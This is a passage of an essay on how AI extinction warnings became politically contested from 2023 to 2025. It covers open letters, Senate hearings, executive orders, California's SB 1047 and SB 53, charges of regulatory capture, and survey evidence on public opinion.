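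Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, had not signed either. At the start of May he announced that he had left Google, where he had worked since it bought his company for $44 million in 2013 (Fortune, 2023). According to DW, he wrote on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. He told Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator* that he left because he was finding technical work harder at 75, because he wanted to escape the self-censorship that comes with any employer, and because he thought his praise of Google would be "much more credible if I'm not there".

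Hinton's resignation comes close to a warning against his own interest, because he gave up a senior post and publicly regretted the work that had made him famous. But he was already near retirement, so he gave up less by leaving than a 40-year-old researcher would have.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Alan Robock, who had led the later simulations of nuclear winter. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the moment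 to the discussions among nuclear scientists before the atomic bomb in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The press release also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

Signing the pause letter was potentially much more damaging to an AI company than signing the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute's letter proposed a specific measure that would have delayed OpenAI's next model, and none of the three lab heads is among its prominent signatories. All three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which proposed no measure, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would have accepted real limits on their companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) is more charitable and suggests that the laboratories would like a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors carried on.

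### How the press and politicians responded

At a White House briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped. Some reporters laughed, and the press secretary moved on to the administration's existing work on AI.

Early news coverage did not divide neatly along party lines. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported the left's objections to the pause letter to a conservative business audience, while *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, on the left-leaning site AlterNet, reported the extinction statement largely in the Center for AI Safety's own words. Some of the sharpest scepticism came from scientific and mainstream publications. *Big bang, low bar*, which argues for taking AI risk seriously, replies to a *Nature* editorial that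 urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. It also cites a *Washington Post* article that called the danger purely hypothetical.

The Senate's best-known hearing on the subject took place on 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement. Hendrix (2023) published the exchanges in *Transcript*. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, regretted that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman proposed that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability. Senators in both parties liked the idea of a new federal agency for AI. The law firm Pillsbury named the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the idea's supporters. According to The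 Hill, Republicans and Democrats asked largely similar questions.

The senators agreed mostly about harms other than extinction. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that they ought to find out what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but still did not mention extinction. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Hawley's office, drew attention to elections and companies' legal liability. The bipartisanship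 of May 2023 was real, but it shows little about whether either party believed in AI risk.

The subcommittee heard more about extreme dangers in July, when Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified. In September Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced AI models, similar to what Altman had suggested, but Congress did not pass the proposal.

President Biden acted alone on 30 October, with an executive order of more than 100 pages. Companies training models above a very high threshold of computing power had to tell the government and share their safety test results. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and fraud. Two Democrats in Congress, Pramila Jayapal and Ed Markey, welcomed it mainly for these protections. In *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden's AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023), they thanked Biden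 for including principles from the White House's earlier "AI Bill of Rights". Vice President Kamala Harris argued in London on 1 November that if a faulty algorithm cost an old man his health insurance, that would be an existential threat to him.

News outlets gave conflicting accounts of the technology industry's reaction to Biden's order. Axios (2023) reported that technology groups praised it, while The Washington Times (2023), a conservative newspaper, described it as under fire from "Big Tech and free-market advocates". Both could find examples because the industry was divided. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned that red tape could stall innovation and help China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, approved of the order's emphasis on testing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that voluntary guidelines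 would become de facto regulation. Most objections in the autumn of 2023 concerned the size of government, a familiar dispute between the parties. Donald Trump revoked the order soon after returning to office in 2025.

### The charge of distraction

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the pause letter within days. The Future of Life Institute had cited their 2021 paper on large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as the first source for its claim that AI poses profound risks. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), the four agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text, but accused it of "fearmongering and AI hype".

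They argued that AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking artists' work and concentrating power in a few hands, and that the institute had drawn attention away from these harms towards imaginary ones. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from companies to machines, which cannot be sued or fined. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products did.

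They also attacked the institute's outlook as longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks. Gebru developed this criticism with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. The two coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traced the group's roots to early twentieth-century eugenics. Torres argued that people who count trillions of possible future lives can come to treat almost any present suffering as unimportant. If so, a longtermist might warn of extinction on very slight evidence, and listeners would have reason to discount the warning.

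The Future of Life Institute answered that discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs were "deeply concerning" too and that nobody had to choose between the two sets of problems. It cited its support for European AI legislation as evidence. In October it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter about both present harms and emerging threats, listed in *FLI Open Letters*. A more basic weakness in the argument about ideology is that extinction would kill everyone now alive, so nobody needs to value the distant future to want to prevent it. Many signatories had no known connection with longtermism, and McKibben had spent decades campaigning about climate change, which is already doing damage. Longtermists' values may explain why they began to study AI risk early, but they don't affect whether engineers can control a system more capable than themselves.

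Whether warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms is a factual question, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into two steps. Critics have to show that the warnings increased hype or made technology executives more prominent, and then that this drew effort away from present harms. The paper finds gaps at both steps. For instance, ChatGPT itself is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment, and greater investment need not make people care less about bias. But the paper accepts that warnings could distract if speakers discussed only future systems and played down current harms.

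In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants (9,300 American and 1,500 British). One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

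The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from those of the control group. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some differences were likely to appear by chance. The last column shows whether each difference was still statistically significant after they corrected for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction |
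|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | yes |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | yes |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | no |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | yes |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | no |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | no |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | no |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | no |
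| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | just short |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | no |

If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, the seven differences for those harms should be negative. Six are positive, including the only clearly significant one, which shows greater concern. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. A fall is plausible, since bias in hiring may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

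This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms. It does not fully answer Gebru and her colleagues, who were mainly concerned with how legislators, funders and journalists use limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same point. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a Senate subcommittee has to divide its hearing time between them. Even on this point, the record of 2023 gives the critics little support, because senators spent most of the May hearing on present harms and Biden's order covered both present and future ones. But nobody can know how much more Congress would have done about discrimination or privacy if the letters had never appeared.

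### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2023, as governments prepared for an international AI safety summit in Britain, two prominent researchers accused large companies of using fear to suppress competition. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some big technology firms were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting regulatory capture. He told researchers who shared their fears that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research, and that if they succeeded, a few companies would control the technology.

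The economic reasoning is sound. A licence has fixed costs, such as lawyers, audits and months of delay, which a company worth billions can absorb but a start-up may not survive. Open-source developers also cannot promise a regulator that nobody will misuse their models, because anyone can download and modify them. Talk of extinction helps to justify the strictest rules, because almost any restriction seems acceptable when the alternative is the end of humanity. Altman had in fact asked the Senate to require licences. An essay in Undark added that warning of a hypothetical threat demands far less of AI companies than dealing with the harm their products already cause.

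Critics had applied similar reasoning to the pause letter. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would mainly have affected OpenAI, and *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that it would have given signatories' companies time to catch up. Musk, the most obvious example, had left OpenAI on poor terms in 2018 and had registered a new AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before the letter's date. His foundation was the largest listed donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's version of the problem "benefits the supporters of FLI". By the institute's account, however, its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others, and Musk took no part in drafting it.

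One way to test the charge is to ask what the signatories stood to gain or lose.

| Signatory | Position in spring 2023 | Signed | Possible stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Heads of frontier labs | Extinction statement | Licences could burden rivals, but strict limits would hurt their own companies |
| Musk | Head of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and founder of xAI | Pause letter | A pause would have held back OpenAI while xAI got started |
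| Emad Mostaque | Head of Stability AI, a start-up known for open models | Both | A pause would have spared his company, but licences might have harmed it |
| Hinton | Recently resigned from Google | Extinction statement | He had given up his post |
| Bengio and Russell | University professors | Both | No frontier lab to protect, though their research could attract more funding |
| Andrew Barto | Retired professor | Both | No obvious commercial gain |

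Capture could explain the first two rows but explains the others badly. Hinton replied to Ng that his own departure from Google to speak freely did not fit a conspiracy by big technology companies. Gebru and her colleagues had a partial answer, that academics in AI are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Many do take company money, and a professor who studies AI risk becomes more important if people believe in that risk. But these incentives are much weaker than an executive's, and company money is more likely to encourage an academic to praise the technology than to warn that it might kill everyone.

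The executives' behaviour neither fully supports the charge of regulatory capture nor rules it out. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal later quoted, so he did not invent the danger to protect the company. At the hearing he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few firms able to train the largest models, including OpenAI (GeekWire, 2023). That would exempt today's start-ups, but not one that grew into a serious rival. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. This lobbying is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI wanted as much regulation as possible, though a company seeking regulatory capture might well ask for some rules and resist others. Other large firms openly opposed licences. IBM's representative told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular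 uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

LeCun and Ng had commercial interests too. Meta, LeCun's employer, gave away its language models, so restrictions on open models would have damaged its strategy, and Ng ran a fund that invested in AI start-ups. Anyone who discounts Altman's warning because of his commercial interests should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason. That leaves the academics, who were also divided, and the arguments themselves, which do not depend on anyone's honesty. Critics have nevertheless continued to allege regulatory capture, as David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, did against Anthropic in 2025.

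### The charge of a pretext for control

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He argued that technology is the main source of human progress and that society had suffered a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology. He said the campaign had operated under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". He wrote that many of these ideas derived from communism.

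Andreessen had argued more carefully in June, in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old comparison with the prohibition of alcohol, which Baptists had supported out of conviction and bootleggers for profit. In his view, AI had both sincere believers in catastrophe and executives who would profit from regulation, and the bootleggers usually win. He also complained that nobody could say what evidence would disprove the danger. An untestable threat of extinction could justify almost any government power, and officials seldom give powers back. This worry had some basis, since Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that governments should track all sales of advanced AI chips and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban.

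Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, made the same case in more conventional political language. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, he accepted that AI carried some risks but complained that the Biden administration and some of his colleagues had embraced "doomsday AI scenarios as justification for expanded federal regulation". In the committee's *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he added a charge of regulatory capture, accusing large technology companies and the "Radical Left" of working together.

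The fear of excessive power is a good reason to examine each proposed remedy, and the remedies varied widely. Most signatories had not asked for anything like Yudkowsky's ban. Biden's order mainly required companies to report what they were doing, and the Future of Life Institute had proposed a six-month pause. Someone could reject all of these and still believe the danger was real, just as a person can oppose a carbon tax and accept that the planet is warming. Hawley, a conservative Republican, supported licences, which is evidence against the theory that the warnings were a left-wing project. Andreessen also used the kind of reasoning he objected to. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths and that preventing AI from saving people was "a form of murder", which is another sweeping, untestable claim that leaves little room for compromise. His firm's investments in AI companies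 gave him a financial stake in light regulation.

Andreessen said that techno-optimism was not a political philosophy and that it had supporters on the left and the right. But his list tied AI risk to environmentalism and corporate social responsibility, which many conservatives already disliked. He also treated extinction warnings and tech ethics as parts of one campaign against progress, although the two camps had quarrelled all year and Gebru and her colleagues saw the warnings as a threat to work on tech ethics.

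### Why members of the public disagreed

These disputes over motive took place mostly among people who followed AI closely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveyed the wider American public and found that 59% agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked 1,101 more people whether they agreed and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed into themes. Some respondents gave more than one reason.

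| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

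No theme among the reasons concerned the signatories' identity, politics, companies or motives. In the closest published comment, one person remarked that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", questioning their judgement more than their honesty.

The wording may partly explain the most common objection, since people who had just read that AI belonged alongside pandemics and nuclear war often replied that it was less serious than either. Many others mentioned climate change. Among younger respondents, 43.3% said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older ones. Some people evidently did see AI risk as competing with present problems for attention, as Gebru's group feared, but they dismissed the warning rather than neglecting the problems.

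The survey cannot show whether the signatories' identities affected people's views. Rethink Priorities asked people about the sentence and does not mention showing them who had signed it, so many respondents may not have known. People are also poor judges of why they believe things, so someone put off by a billionaire's signature might sincerely give another reason, such as that nuclear war is more urgent.

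## Technologists take political sides, 2024 and 2025

In 2023, technologists arguing about AI risk accused one another of greed and fanaticism more often than of party loyalty. In 2024 several of them publicly backed a candidate for president, and by late 2025 the winner's advisers were treating one frontier lab as a political opponent. Most of these technologists changed allies more than they changed their views on AI risk.

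### California's SB 1047

A dispute among Californian Democrats is some of the best evidence that views on AI safety did not follow party in 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent disasters caused by the most powerful AI models. According to Context's *Battle rages over US's first binding AI safety bill in California*, it applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against incidents that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a developer neglected these precautions and a disaster followed, the state's attorney general could have sued. Unlike the extinction statement, the bill could have cost AI companies money.

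Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun opposed it, as their earlier statements suggested they would. The companies were less consistent. Fortune (2024) described frantic resistance, some of it from companies and AI leaders that had previously called for regulation. OpenAI opposed the bill, although its chief executive had asked the Senate fifteen months earlier to require licences. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic gave it cautious support after Wiener made changes, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). Amodei called the idea that companies would leave California because of the bill "just theatre".

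Party affiliation was an even worse guide to the views of politicians and investors. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed the bill as "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). Marc Andreessen, who had endorsed Donald Trump a month before, also opposed it. Musk had endorsed Trump too, but on 26 August he wrote that California should probably pass the bill because of AI's risk to the public. *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) noted that the bill would probably affect Musk's own company, xAI. Trade unions and the feminist group NOW also supported the bill.

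According to a supporter's account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Musk's endorsement was so welcome because opponents in Silicon Valley had presented the bill as the work of interfering Democrats, whom Musk was famous for disliking. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, Wiener admits that he and Musk were not fans of each other, but says they had common ground on AI safety. The bill's supporters hoped for the effect that researchers had found with Republican climate messengers. Nobody seems to have measured whether Musk's post changed any Republican's mind.

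Andreessen's venture capital firm, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a letter of objections. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that rising training costs would soon push start-ups over the $100 million threshold, and that anyone who modified a large open model could become liable for it. Executives would also have had to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener addressed some of these objections within weeks. He replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties, exempted developers who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model, and barred the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened.

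In an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firm's partners also called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". The charge was weak, because three of the largest companies that the bill would supposedly have protected were fighting it. The bill's opponents faced questions about their own interests. Pelosi had cited an article by Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had funded, and Context reported that Pelosi's husband held between $16 million and $80 million of shares and options in four technology companies. Li denied having a conflict of interest. Pelosi's office said that she owned no shares and was not involved in the transactions.

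House Science Committee Democrats raised a more serious objection. They argued that AI safety was still an unsolved technical problem and that the tests and standards needed to apply the bill were badly underdeveloped. A supporter of the bill could accept both points and still conclude that companies should not release powerful models if nobody knows how to test them properly.

The bill passed the state Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, by Astral Codex Ten's count. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence when smaller ones could prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules to depend on whether people used a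 model in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

Astral Codex Ten dismisses this reasoning because opponents had mostly complained that the bill would cover too many small developers. It suspects that wealthy donors influenced Newsom, but offers no proof, and his second point resembles the one IBM made to the Senate in 2023. Newsom was probably not following public opinion. A poll with neutral wording agreed by both sides found that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support from both Democrats and Republicans.

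After the veto, some of the bill's supporters talked about allying with unions and anti-misinformation campaigners. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had opposed the bill, warned that this could turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause". He thought that would be a mistake, since most people in the movement were optimistic about technology and wary of heavy state intervention.

### The 2024 election

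AI policy was already dividing the national parties. The Republican Party (2024) promised in its July platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump had made the same promise at a rally in late 2023, according to Defense One (2024). The platform's short passage on AI did not mention AI risk. Republicans probably meant the order's provisions on discrimination and civil rights, but repealing it would also remove its requirement that companies report their safety tests.

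Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute blamed Biden for the division in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*. He said that Biden's decision to act alone "quickly politicized this issue" and ended the bipartisan momentum in Congress. The timing gives his claim some support, because Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licences for advanced models only weeks before the order. But the order did not prevent Congress from passing their proposal.

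Voters had not divided in the same way. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over moving as fast as possible. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, ran the poll. The wording made caution sound sensible, but that would not explain why the two parties' supporters chose it at the same rate.

Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, minutes after a gunman wounded the former president at a rally (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk endorses Trump after shooting at campaign rally*). He later spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump three days after Musk. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) describes their complaints about Biden's policies on taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. They feared that Biden's AI order would give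 a few large companies control of the industry. Andreessen also claimed that officials had told them the government could make whole areas of mathematics secret, as it had once done with nuclear physics. But he said the "final straw" was a proposed tax on gains on assets that owners had not yet sold.

Amodei supported Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, writing on Facebook before the election that she would be "the steadier hand". He said he was not speaking for Anthropic. *DOD Awards Massive AI Contract*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire, quotes this post and one from 2018 in which he urged people to "vote against this clown", meaning Trump. It also lists his recorded donations, including $37,800 to Biden and $47,750 to the Democratic National Committee. Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic and the main funder of much AI risk research, gave about $37 million to a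 committee supporting Harris.

None of the three men seems to have adopted his view of AI risk to suit his candidate. Musk had been warning about AI for ten years, and Andreessen had attacked such warnings a year before he endorsed Trump. Amodei had left OpenAI in 2020 over safety concerns, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*. Andreessen's opposition to AI regulation was instead one of his reasons for supporting Trump. He and Amodei were still arguing about regulation after the election. *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024) reports that Amodei criticised the claim that governments should not regulate AI because it is "just math".

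OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in late 2024, and its president, Greg Brockman, has given $25 million to a committee supporting Trump, according to Futurism.

### Safety and "woke AI" under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a law firm's briefing, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the revocation in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025). He said "AI doomers & decels" had worked hard for the order. "Decels" are people who want to slow technology down, though nothing in the order called for a slowdown.

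Vice President J. D. Vance explained the new approach at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *Read*, which printed the speech. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities: keeping American AI ahead of the world, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and making sure that workers benefited. Vance also borrowed an argument from the critics of 2023, saying that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", in a passage quoted by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. He conceded that some safety concerns remained but thought opportunity mattered more.

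The administration was more concerned about political bias. A new order in January called for AI free from ideological bias, and Fortune (2025) noted that this matched Musk's warnings about "woke AI" (AI that reflects liberal views). On 23 July Trump signed another order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as a particular threat to accurate answers. Republicans who heard that AI was dangerous might now think first of left-wing bias in chatbots.

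Some work on AI risk continued under other names. In June the Commerce Department renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but kept it running. Dean Ball, who had by then joined the White House, helped write the AI Action Plan that Trump released in July. Most of the plan was about building faster, but it also recommended research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of the most advanced models for threats to national security.

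From January to May, Musk worked for Trump as head of the Department of Government Efficiency, a unit set up to cut federal staff and spending. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February that he put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at about 20%, but there was no public sign that he used his position to slow AI down. Within days of leaving, he attacked Trump's tax and spending bill as ruinously expensive, and in July he announced plans for a new political party. By September the two were speaking again. Musk's warnings about AI hardly changed during these months, so anyone who judged them by his closeness to Trump would have had to change their mind repeatedly.

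### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay describing AI as a "real and mysterious creature" whose behaviour was hard to predict. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Nextgov/FCW, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). 404 Media also quoted him as saying that the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

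People then took sides largely according to their politics. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His venture capital firm had invested in the company. Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks's criticism in one word. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that effective altruists and the "AI safety lobby" had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry at losing influence.

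Krishnan was partly right about the movement's politics, and The Daily Wire names four former Biden advisers who went to work with Anthropic. But these political ties do not show that the company was exaggerating the dangers. To support his charge of regulatory capture, Sacks has to show what Anthropic stood to gain.

The main law in question was California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September. It was a milder successor to SB 1047 and required the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. According to Nolan, Anthropic was the only major lab to support it. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption makes it hard to argue that Anthropic wanted the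 law to crush start-ups. Critics could more plausibly point to the small advantage Anthropic did gain, since it already published its safety procedures and the law put pressure on large rivals that were less open.

Most of Amodei's statement, published on 21 October, was about Anthropic's relations with the government. He wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" and said he strongly agreed with Vance that people should maximise AI's benefits and minimise its harms. He mentioned the company's $200 million defence contract, which later became the subject of a bitter dispute, and the former Trump officials on its advisory council. He also cited a conservative think tank's finding that Anthropic's main model was less politically biased than most competitors'. Sacks had accused the company of frightening people, but Amodei did not restate the case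 that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. He said the company had deliberately presented itself as "a foe of the Trump administration", which was easier to argue because of Amodei's old Facebook posts.

### Opposition to AI on the right

Many conservatives did not share the White House's enthusiasm. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to use Trump's tax and spending bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, an attempt at preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The ban failed because of Republican resistance. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to it, and Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the final effort to remove it, wanted states to be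 free to protect children and musicians. The margin exaggerates the opposition, however, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's chief advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, campaigned against the ban on his podcast, *War Room*. When a second attempt in Congress also failed, Trump signed an executive order in December aimed at limiting state AI laws. AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* (2025), an opinion article, argues that neither party had a leader able to reassure a frightened public, and names Hawley and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, among the Republicans raising concerns.

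Some religious conservatives find the aim of building superhuman AI offensive, even if it can be done safely. They believe people have a unique dignity because God made them in his image, and they see attempts to create a superior being, or to merge people with machines, as a rejection of that belief. Bannon's podcast has its own editor for transhumanism, Joe Allen. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had addressed the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity and labour. That month, two evangelical leaders friendly to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him about the dangers of AI and asked him to lead its development responsibly. Religion led Peter Thiel to the opposite conclusion, and he associates the Antichrist with people who want to stop technology.

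Other conservatives came to the subject out of concern for children. In September 2025 Hawley held a hearing at which parents described how chatbots had encouraged their teenage children to harm or kill themselves. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family life, campaigned against preemption partly for this reason. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reported the institute's survey of almost 6,200 Americans. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 38% of parents were worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects.

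Hawley linked these concerns to a populist defence of workers. In a 2025 speech he said AI was working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helping to install a rich and powerful elite. In the survey, 27% of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, and people without a degree worried more than graduates. Republicans had won many of these voters since 2016 and risked losing them if the party allied itself with AI companies.

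Worries about chatbots and jobs are separate from worries about AI risk, but they give people a reason to distrust AI companies. Someone who doubts that a company can make a chatbot safe for a 14-year-old may also doubt that it can control a machine cleverer than its engineers. The survey gives some support for this connection, since 70% of voters wanted companies penalised if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. In the same month that Hawley held his hearing on chatbots, he and Blumenthal also proposed a bill to test advanced models for dangers that included loss of human control.

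Toscano and Stone also showed voters statements about AI from five public figures, with the names removed.

| Author of the statement | Main point | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Developers must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against workers and benefits an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape to win | 35% |
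| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

This doesn't show how the speaker's identity affects agreement, because no other group read the same words with the names attached. The pope's statement was also easier to accept than the others, since few people oppose moral discernment.

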